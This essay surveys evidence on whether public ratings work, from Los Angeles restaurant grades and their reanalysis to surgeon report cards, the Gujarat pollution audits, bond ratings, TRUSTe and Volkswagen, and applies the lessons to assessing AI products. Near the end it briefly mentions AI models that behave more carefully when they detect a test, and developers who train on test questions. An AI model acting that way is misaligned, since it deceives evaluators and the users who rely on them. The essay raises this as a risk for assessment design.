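In January 1998 Los Angeles County began putting hygiene grades in restaurant windows. No other county in Southern California changed its grading rules around that time, so researchers could compare Los Angeles with its neighbours, which the histories of safety marks don't allow. Two decades later, another team re-examined the hospital records and found that food poisoning had fallen just as fast in the neighbouring counties. By then the Los Angeles grades had become the best-known example of a public rating that makes a product safer.

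### From inspection points to a letter

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years, but diners did not see the results. In November 1997 a local television station spent three evenings broadcasting hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county's supervisors voted to introduce cards showing each restaurant's inspection grade. Each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to make restaurants display the cards. In cities without such a rule, inspectors still issued cards, but displaying them was optional.

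Today an inspector visits each restaurant unannounced one to three times a year, starts from 100 points and deducts points for each violation. The Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Reference Guide for the Food Official Inspection Report* sets the deduction at four points for a major violation, which poses an immediate health hazard, two for a minor violation and one for a lapse in good practice, such as inadequate ventilation. A score of 90 or more earns an A, which the department's *Grading and Posting Requirements for Retail Food Facilities* describes as "generally superior" food handling. Scores in the 80s earn a B and scores in the 70s a C, and a restaurant that scores below 70 has to display its numerical score.

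Diners therefore can tell a 90 from an 89 but not from a 100. An owner who dislikes the grade can pay for a second full inspection, which the same inspector must carry out. This cost between $330 and $440 in 2019–2020, according to *Essays in Public Economics and Urban Economics* (Gan, 2024).

### The original finding

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined records of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California from 1995 to 1999. Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to about 90 during the study, but the county had also changed its scoring rules twice. After allowing for those changes, Jin and Leslie attributed a rise of 4.4 points to compulsory grade cards.

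Diners responded to the cards. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score rose or fell. Once restaurants had to display the cards, those with an A earned 5.7% more than before the cards, those with a B earned 0.7% more, and those with a C earned 1% less. For the average restaurant, with revenue of about $260,000 a year, an A added nearly $15,000. Inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card served as a control group.

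Where display was voluntary, restaurants with an A gained only 3.3%, and those with a B or C did not do clearly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that news reports had led diners to think the cards were compulsory everywhere, so they assumed that a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet. These diners gave such restaurants the benefit of the doubt, which helped owners with poor grades, whereas the theory of voluntary disclosure requires customers to assume the worst about a seller who discloses nothing.

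The theory also implies that clean restaurants should have advertised their scores long before the county required it. Jin and Leslie suspect they didn't because there was no standard format. If so, the county helped partly by giving scores a shared definition, since a handwritten "94" in a window means little to a diner who doesn't know how inspectors score.

Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or kinder inspectors, and Jin and Leslie used the hospital records to find out which. In 1998, admissions for illnesses that nearly always come from food fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Comparing the two changes is a method called difference-in-differences:

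effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before).

The method gives the right answer only if admissions in both places would have changed in the same way without the grades. As a second check, Jin and Leslie compared food-related admissions with admissions for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which restaurant hygiene should not affect. They estimated that compulsory cards cut food-related admissions by 20%.

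Some of that fall could have come from diners moving to cleaner restaurants, even if no kitchen improved. Jin and Leslie tracked how revenue shifted between high-scoring and low-scoring restaurants and concluded that these moves did not explain the whole fall. They also found 19% fewer violations involving the building itself, such as broken lavatories or poor ventilation. An inspector cannot easily ignore such defects, because the next inspector would see them too.

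The finding was very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, including New York City and South Korea, adopted restaurant grades after the study appeared. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

### The salmonella outbreak

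Ho and colleagues had no objection to the result when they began planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding King County. They wanted to use hospital admissions as their main measure, but admissions for food poisoning are so few and vary so much that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect. To find out why such a fall had been easy to detect in Los Angeles, they extended the hospital data to cover 1983–2009. They also collected salmonella reports going back to 1964 and, for 1990–2015, the cases of food-borne disease that Californian doctors and laboratories must report to health departments.

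The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It peaked in the south of the state around 1994 and barely affected the north. The main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter hygiene, and cases fell for the rest of the decade. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, after the peak, so the decline looked like an effect of the grades.

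Neighbouring Orange County has not graded restaurants in modern times, and its salmonella cases fell at least as sharply:

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles begins grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran placebo tests, which look for an effect in places where there can't be one. They applied Jin and Leslie's model to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had started grading in 1998. The model produced a fall in food-related admissions of about 24% for compulsory display, compared with 27% when they reran it for Los Angeles. Grading couldn't have caused the fall in the other counties, so something else must have, and it could have caused the fall in Los Angeles too.

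The original model also wrongly assumed that, outside Los Angeles, admissions for food-related illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend. In the rest of Southern California, food-related admissions fell by 19 log points (close to 19%) after 1997, while the others rose by 9. The model averaged the two and treated both as falling by 5. Measured against that average, food-related admissions in Los Angeles appeared to fall by an extra 15 points and other digestive admissions to rise by an extra 14, for a combined apparent effect of nearly 30. When Ho and colleagues let each type of illness follow its own trend, the effect disappeared.

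The result also depends on the comparison group. The corrected model still gives a fall of about 18% when all of California is the comparison group and the diseases and years are those Jin and Leslie originally used. But Jin and Leslie left out campylobacter, the other leading cause of bacterial food poisoning. When Ho and colleagues add it, the estimate becomes smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

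### The reply and what survives

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They found a pronounced difference from the centre and north of the state, but no significant difference from the rest of the south. They suggested that the grades might have had benefits outside the county, which would explain why neighbouring counties improved too. They also accepted that estimates from the corrected model were "more trustworthy".

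Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that such spillovers would have to reach across ten counties and 55,000 square miles. San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford, Connecticut, is from New York. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants, which inspectors visited once or twice a year, so any benefit should have appeared there first and grown as more restaurants posted their grade cards. Instead, the effect in the model is the same size across Southern California in the first three months. Spillovers that wide would also undermine the original study, which relied on comparing Los Angeles with places that the grades did not affect.

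Handan-Nader and Ho also added two earlier years, 1993 and 1994, to the tests in the reply. With those years included, only the rest of Southern California had followed the same trend as Los Angeles before grading began, which makes it the only suitable comparison.

Their explanation is much more convincing than spillovers, because the decline began about four years before the grades and has a known cause. But the reanalysis does not prove that the grades had no effect on health. With Southern California as the comparison and data from 1993 to 2009, it estimates that compulsory display raised admissions by 3%, plus or minus about 18 percentage points, which is also consistent with a modest benefit.

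The randomised trial in Seattle and King County is better evidence on this point, because chance decided when each area received its grades. It counted illnesses instead of the much rarer hospital admissions and, according to Handan-Nader and Ho, found no evidence of any health benefit. The trial had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illnesses, but could easily have missed a 5% fall.

People still repeat the older claim. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a page that encourages local governments to adopt grading, links the Los Angeles programme to a 13.1% fall in hospital admissions. Food Safety Magazine has reported on a survey in which health agencies that graded restaurants had 61% fewer outbreaks, on average, than agencies that did not. But the agencies chose whether to grade, and those that did may have had more money or better inspectors. Los Angeles also shows that comparing places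 with different histories can mislead.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the evidence that diners respond to grades stands. The fall in building violations also stands, but it is weak evidence of fewer salmonella cases. The rise in scores is harder to interpret, because without the hospital data it is difficult to tell whether kitchens became cleaner or inspectors became more lenient.

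### How an A became ordinary

Jin and Leslie had already noticed signs that inspectors were lenient. Before 1998 the distribution of scores was smooth. Once inspectors issued grade cards, a spike appeared at 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie thought it more plausible that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short than that restaurants cleaned just enough to reach 90.

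Between 2000 and 2010, 493 county inspectors carried out 336,208 inspections of 27,119 restaurants. The more often the same inspector had visited a restaurant, the higher its grades were, and grades dropped when a new inspector took over. When the previous inspector had made about 2.7 times as many visits, the new one was 71% more likely to lower the grade. A kitchen is unlikely to become dirtier just as a new inspector arrives, so the earlier grades were probably too high. Familiar inspectors were also more likely to mark rules as "not observed", which avoids a deduction. The same 2.7-fold increase in visits went with a 10% higher likelihood of a customer complaint to the health department.

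Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that a new restaurant inspector in Florida reports 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit. They think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention the first time they see a kitchen. Rotating inspectors would help whether the cause is reduced attention or friendship with the people they inspect.

Restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles can deduct either two or four points for 11 types of violation, depending on severity, which makes leniency easier to measure. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, found that inspectors were 28–40% more likely to choose the smaller deduction when a restaurant was on the edge of a higher grade, even compared with inspections of cleaner restaurants. Where the choice could change the letter grade, manipulation probably raised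 the grade 27% of the time.

The county tried to fix the problem by changing how it scores restaurants. Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Changes to the Retail Food Facility Grading System* (2016) announced a rule that deducts three extra points from a restaurant with two or more major violations. Two major violations now leave a restaurant with 89 points and a B, instead of 92 points and an A.

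Inspectors adapted to the new rule. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, compared similar inspections and found that use of the smaller deduction rose by 46% where the rule put a letter grade at stake, relative to inspections where it did not. The inspectors who shifted most toward the smaller deduction seem to have been stricter than their colleagues in general, so a county that dismissed them might end up with a worse record of conditions in its kitchens.

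According to Gan, more than 94% of routine inspections from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 still resulted in an A after the rule took effect, and more than 13% resulted in a score of exactly 90. Restaurants whose A was probably inflated were more likely to face a later complaint investigation that found violations than restaurants that had earned theirs. An owner with an inflated A also avoids a repeat inspection that might have prompted a clean-up.

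Gan traces part of the leniency to inspectors' career incentives. Routine inspections count towards promotion, but the repeat inspections that owners request do not, and owners who get a B are much more likely to request one. Inspectors who had recently done more repeat inspections were more likely to round a restaurant up to an A. The county pays the inspectors, so grades can be inflated even when the seller does not choose or pay the assessor.

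Diners learn little from an A when nearly every restaurant has one, and a B or C works mainly as a warning. *Digitizing Disclosure* tested hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco. Posting the scores reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, and an alert shown only on the worst restaurants' pages reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to receive a second one. Showing customers a bad result while they are choosing seems to work better than giving almost every restaurant a good grade.

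### Surgeons who could choose their patients

Unlike restaurants, which have little control over who comes in, surgeons can decline to operate. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of individual hospitals and surgeons for heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that the formulas leave out, so a surgeon could improve their published record by turning away a frail patient.

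The first results, reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994), showed that the adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. But these figures cover only patients who had the operation, so they would also improve if surgeons stopped accepting the hardest cases.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by also following elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, because report cards can influence who gets an operation but not, in principle, who has a heart attack. The study used records from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, to compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states before and after the report cards.

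Bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital spending in the year before surgery, a measure of how ill they were, fell by roughly 4–5%. Surgeons did more bypass operations overall, but the additional ones went to healthier patients. The report cards helped match very sick patients with suitable hospitals, but costs rose and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

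*Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (Schneider and Epstein, 1996) surveyed heart specialists in Pennsylvania. Among surgeons, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Among cardiologists, who refer patients for surgery, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

The death count was accurate, but it was misleading because the patients had changed. Nobody had to bend the scoring rules, as the Los Angeles inspectors did. A company selling a diagnostic AI system could lower its published error rate in the same way, by selling only to clinics with straightforward cases. An outside rater could prevent this by testing every system on the same set of cases.

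### Nutrition labels on real shelves

*Effects of Front-of-Pack Labels on the Nutritional Quality of Supermarket Food Purchases* (Dubois et al., 2021) tested whether buyers use ratings in ordinary shops. For ten weeks in 2016, researchers put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products in 40 French supermarkets, each of which used one of four competing label designs. Another 20 supermarkets had no new labels. The products were breads, pastries, canned meals and fresh prepared dishes, and the data covered almost 1.7 million purchases.

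The best label was Nutri-Score, which grades food from a green A to a red E. It raised purchases of the most nutritious third of products in each category by 14%, but did not reduce purchases of the least nutritious. Overall, it improved the nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought by 2.5%. The four labels' effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies.

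People in a laboratory usually have time to read a label and few distractions, while a shopper may be in a hurry, looking after a child or already set on a favourite brand. An experiment can therefore show which of two labels people understand better and still greatly overstate how much either would change what they buy. This is a reason for caution about nutrition-style labels for AI when the only evidence for them comes from surveys and laboratory choices.

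The trial may have understated the benefit of a permanent label, because ten weeks of temporary stickers gave manufacturers no time or reason to change their recipes. A permanent label might do more good by leading a few large manufacturers to use less salt than by informing millions of shoppers. Nutri-Score also worked better in categories where nutritional quality varied widely, so products had different grades, whereas most Los Angeles restaurants had the same grade.

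### Crash tests and driver deaths

Researchers can check crash-test ratings, unlike restaurant grades, against deaths in the same models of car. But cautious people may choose highly rated cars, and they would have fewer crashes in any car. *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994), a study for the US road-safety regulator, largely avoided this problem by comparing the two drivers in the same crash. When cars of equal weight collided and both drivers wore seat belts, the driver of the car with the good test result was 20–25% less likely to die than the driver of the car with the poor one.

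The link is even stronger for side impacts. Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, compared drivers in driver's-side crashes by their cars' ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. After accounting for differences between drivers and vehicles, they found that drivers of cars rated "good" were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor". The reduction was 64% for "acceptable" cars and 49% for "marginal" ones.

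These results show that the rating measures something real, but they don't show that publishing it saved lives, because regulation and better engineering were also making cars safer. A frontal rating compares only cars of similar weight. In a head-on collision with a heavy vehicle, the driver of a small five-star car can still be in much more danger than the other driver.

Crash ratings are more reliable than restaurant grades or surgeons' report cards, mainly because it is harder to change the result without changing the car. Instruments in a dummy record the force of the impact, so no inspector has to decide how many points to deduct. The institute generally buys its test cars from dealers, and carmakers cannot choose the barrier the cars hit. To get a better rating, a carmaker usually has to build a stronger car, which protects people whether or not they knew about the rating. To validate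 an AI rating in the same way, researchers would need to know how many harms each product caused and how much people used it.

Carmakers can still concentrate on the part of the car that the test hits. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side strikes a barrier. Carmakers strengthened their cars, and ratings improved. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with good ratings in that test and crashed them on the passenger's side instead. Only one would have earned a good rating. The following year the institute began rating the passenger's side too.

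## Tests of whether assessors report what they find

In the Indian state of Gujarat, a factory could choose, pay and replace the auditor who measured its pollution, whereas a carmaker cannot dismiss the institute that crash-tests its cars. In theory, such an issuer-pays arrangement leads to lenient results, but researchers can rarely test this because they seldom know what an honest assessor would have found. Four economists and the state regulator had independent engineers repeat the Gujarat auditors' measurements, and changed how half the factories got their auditors.

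### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Every plant that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be reapproved every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their approval over an inaccurate report.

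Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while proper sampling and analysis at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged so little were probably skipping some of the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that qualified for these audits. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.

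In the second year the fund also began to pay auditors according to their accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the engineers made surprise visits to a sample of these plants too. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas, but the engineers found that 59% did.

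| Readings for suspended particles | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system: just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Ordinary system: above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| New system: just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 39% | 14% |

Auditors seem to have favoured figures just below the limit because these showed compliance without looking suspiciously low. They also reported some clean plants as dirtier than they were, which suggests they were inventing numbers, not just slightly lowering real ones.

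Across all the pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants in the new one. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, and did not just bring in better ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants from both groups. Plants in the new system polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

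The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. Very dirty plants therefore had much more to lose from an honest audit than plants just above the limit. More truthful reports would probably have done little to reduce river pollution if the regulator had ignored them.

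The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants in the ordinary system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had broken the limits before.

### Four changes at once

Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which change made auditors more honest. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some to fail without the others. If the fund had paid auditors but plants had still chosen them, plants could have picked lenient ones. Without repeat checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing figures. And if plants had still chosen their auditors, an auditor caught by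 a repeat check would still have gained customers from a reputation for leniency.

The accuracy bonus may have changed what assessors reported. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonus began. Reported pollution at the other plants did not jump. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

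A central fund to pay the assessors of AI products would copy only one of the experiment's four parts, and the 80% reduction is not evidence that this part works alone.

### Who pays for bond ratings

A bond rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and a better rating usually means a lower interest rate. In 1970, Moody's, one of the two big American rating agencies, began charging the companies that issue bonds instead of investors. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. In the four years between, both agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different people, which created a natural experiment.

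*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year. A change in the economy would not explain the rise, since it should have affected both agencies' ratings of the same bond.

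According to the published paper (2012), S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit. In these cases, the agency had the most to gain from pleasing the client, or the client most wanted a better rating.

Still, a higher rating is not necessarily wrong. Engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, but the only way to check a bond rating is to wait and see whether the borrower pays. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) used this test and found that after the agencies began charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. The suggested reason is that a company shares confidential information more readily with a rater it has hired. If so, S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low because it had less information.

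Both effects could have been at work. Better information would make ratings more accurate, but it doesn't as easily explain why they rose only for some bonds, unless their issuers also had the most good news to share. The switch is strong evidence that the payer affects the rating, and weaker evidence that having issuers pay made ratings less useful to investors.

Evidence from around the 2008 financial crisis is less favorable to the agencies. According to the Review of Finance, one study found that agencies were most optimistic about whichever type of security was earning them the most. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from rating structured finance (securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages) as from rating corporate bonds, but by 2009 corporate bonds were earning them more. Duflo and colleagues cite another study, of a single agency, in which an internal monitoring team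 judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the US think tank the Progressive Policy Institute, defends the issuer-pays model. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This counts in the agencies' favour, since worthless ratings would not have put the securities in the right order. But investors also relied on the level of the rating. If a top grade is supposed to mean almost no risk, and many securities with that grade default, the agencies have misled investors even if lower-rated securities did worse.

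Charging investors for ratings also creates a conflict of interest, because investors who already hold a bond want it to look safe. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), raters who charge investors tend to give ratings that favour their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who scrutinise the rating. Gujarat avoided both conflicts by paying auditors from a central fund, so their pay did not depend on whether anyone liked the result.

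### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold one of the best-known privacy seals on the early web. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year for it, and Microsoft and eBay displayed it. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network, offered a rival seal, examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local bureau.

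Theory predicts that a seal with lax standards will attract bad sellers. In 2006, Edelman tested this on about half a million popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated system visited sites as a customer might. The system gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

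| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. One certified site, which promised free gifts, led to 485 emails a week. Complex commercial sites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and the TRUSTe sites still did worse.

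The evidence in favour of BBBOnLine is much weaker, because it rests on three bad sites. Among sites with downloads or forms, Edelman's estimate for that seal is negative, though this could easily be due to chance. BBBOnLine also certified few sites, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

TRUSTe's membership got worse as it grew. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 sites in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This fits the prediction that a lax seal gets worse with age. But Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, and assumed that sites that were untrustworthy in 2006 had always been so.

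TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, and said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on TRUSTe's member list only because of a database error. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe was right that its rules covered how sites disclosed and used personal data, and did not limit spyware or the number of emails. A site could therefore follow the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But a visitor who saw the seal at a checkout was unlikely to know this. The changes TRUSTe required may also have improved some sites' privacy policies, but the study did not measure that.

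TRUSTe rarely punished its members. Edelman counted two certificates revoked in TRUSTe's first ten years. TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change its practices.

In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. It also said TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC (2015) made the settlement order final the following March, barring the company from misrepresenting its certification process.

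Consumer groups complained that the sum was too small to deter anyone. The FTC replied that it was a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missing reviews, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. TRUSTe may therefore have given back less than it earned from reviews it did not do. The case shows that for years TRUSTe often failed to check sites, though it does not prove that the unreviewed sites were bad.

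### How people react to a doubtful seal

Website visitors might protect themselves by ignoring seals that don't deserve their trust. In *Why So Skeptical?*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when they learn that a seal is weak. They showed 757 Americans the website of an invented cloud storage service, which displayed an invented security seal. Most participants then read one of four versions of a magazine article, which described the seal as reliable or unreliable and the organisation behind it as credible or not. A control group read no article.

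People who thought the seal was unreliable, or that its issuer was not credible, became more sceptical of it. Sceptical participants also trusted the storage service less, felt less protected, and were more likely to think the company was trying to manipulate them. A seller can therefore lose trust by displaying a seal with a poor reputation, even if its product is sound.

This is partly good news, because it means people can adjust their trust when someone tells them what a seal is worth. But unlike ordinary shoppers, the participants had just read an article on the subject. Most of TRUSTe's visitors had no reason to suspect that it had missed its reviews. The experiment also measured what people said about a service they could not use, so it gives little idea of how many customers a discredited seal would drive away.

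### Products that pass without deserving to

The Energy Star label for efficient appliances once relied largely on manufacturers' own claims. In 2009 and early 2010, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers and 20 products and applied for the label. The programme approved 15 of the products, rejected two and did not respond about the other three. The approved products included an alarm clock that ran on petrol and a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached, which was presented as an air cleaner.

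The investigation showed how easily a dishonest firm could get the label, but not how many real products failed to deserve it. Most manufacturers may have been telling the truth, but the programme had no good way to identify those that were not. From 2011, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the US environmental regulator, required manufacturers to submit laboratory results and get approval from an outside certifier, which also had to retest a sample of products every year. Manufacturers still paid for certification, so the reform kept the issuer-pays model.

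Volkswagen's diesel cars, by contrast, passed real tests. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same false result.

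Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagen models exceeded the emissions limit by wide margins, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year before it admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

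A developer could cheat on an AI test in a similar way, by training a model on the test questions or making it behave more carefully when it detects a test. An outside assessor using published questions would find the cheating hard to notice.

App privacy labels involve no test. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect, and it shows their declarations in its App Store. Kollnig and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, examined 1,759 iPhone apps from the British store. Of the apps declared to collect no data, about 80% contained software from a tracking company, and roughly two thirds contacted a known tracking service when first opened. The second figure is stronger evidence of inaccurate labels, because an app can contain tracking software without using it.

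Google has a similar label for Android apps. In 2023 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared these labels with the privacy policies of 40 popular apps and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. This is weaker evidence because Mozilla compared two statements by the same company rather than testing the apps. Google objected that a privacy policy often covers all of a company's products, so it can mention data that a particular app never collects.

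Some of the false declarations are probably honest mistakes. Developers build apps partly from other companies' software and may not know what data that software sends, much as a company that builds a product on someone else's AI model may not know how the model was trained. A tool that showed developers what their apps transmit could help prevent these mistakes, but stiffer penalties for lying would do little.

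### Can a paid assessor be honest?

Many industries still use issuer-pays, in which the company being assessed pays the assessor. Its defenders reasonably argue that an assessor whose business depends on its reputation has reason not to risk it for one client's fee. If reputation is not enough, the law can make the assessor pay damages for careless work, or someone else can check a sample of its results.

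*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) is a direct test of reputation in Gujarat. It measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms at plants that chose their own auditors. Fifteen reported less pollution, on average, than the engineers found, and for seven of these the gap was too large to attribute to chance. The head of the regulator said that the board knew which auditors were good and which were bad, but this had not driven the bad ones out of business.

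A few auditors did find clients who wanted accuracy. Auditors near the top of the range for accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than those near the bottom, and their clients faced fewer costly penalties. The researchers suggest that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to convince the regulator that they had nothing to hide. With so few audit firms, the difference in pay could be due to chance. If the difference is real, some honest auditors earned more because of their reputation, though most plants still paid for lenient audits.

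Reputation is a better check on assessors when the people who rely on an assessment can tell whether it was right and lose money when it was wrong. Fire insurers who used the early reports from Underwriters Laboratories were in this position. Visitors to sites certified by TRUSTe were not, because if a site sold their email address, they might never learn which one had done it, let alone blame TRUSTe for certifying it.

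Liability has been tested less, because certifiers often avoid it. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed responsibility for the sites it listed. Edelman proposes that certifiers be liable for their worst mistakes if they failed to take reasonable care, and that regulators publish complaints about certified sites. This would give certifiers a reason to turn down bad applicants, though it would also make certificates more expensive.

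Large penalties may not deter cheating when there is no realistic chance of getting caught. The emissions scandal cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion, but the risk of such a loss did not stop the company from cheating for years, presumably because the people responsible did not expect anyone to find out. Gujarat's auditors could, on paper, lose their approval, but most of them ignored that threat, and they too had little chance of getting caught.

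Repeat checks supply that chance, and they have the best evidence behind them, although the Gujarat study tested them only as part of a package. Engineers there rechecked one reading in five, and the auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would choose. The Volkswagen case shows that if a product can detect the original test, the repeat check has to differ from it. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their engineers might have begun to collude with auditors if the scheme had run for longer than two years.

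AI assessments should be easier to repeat than pollution readings in one respect, because a second team can put new questions to the same model without visiting a factory or waiting for it to emit pollution. But the developer has to keep that version available, and the team has to test the version that customers use. Otherwise, a developer that can update its product overnight could pass every check with a model that nobody outside the laboratory uses.

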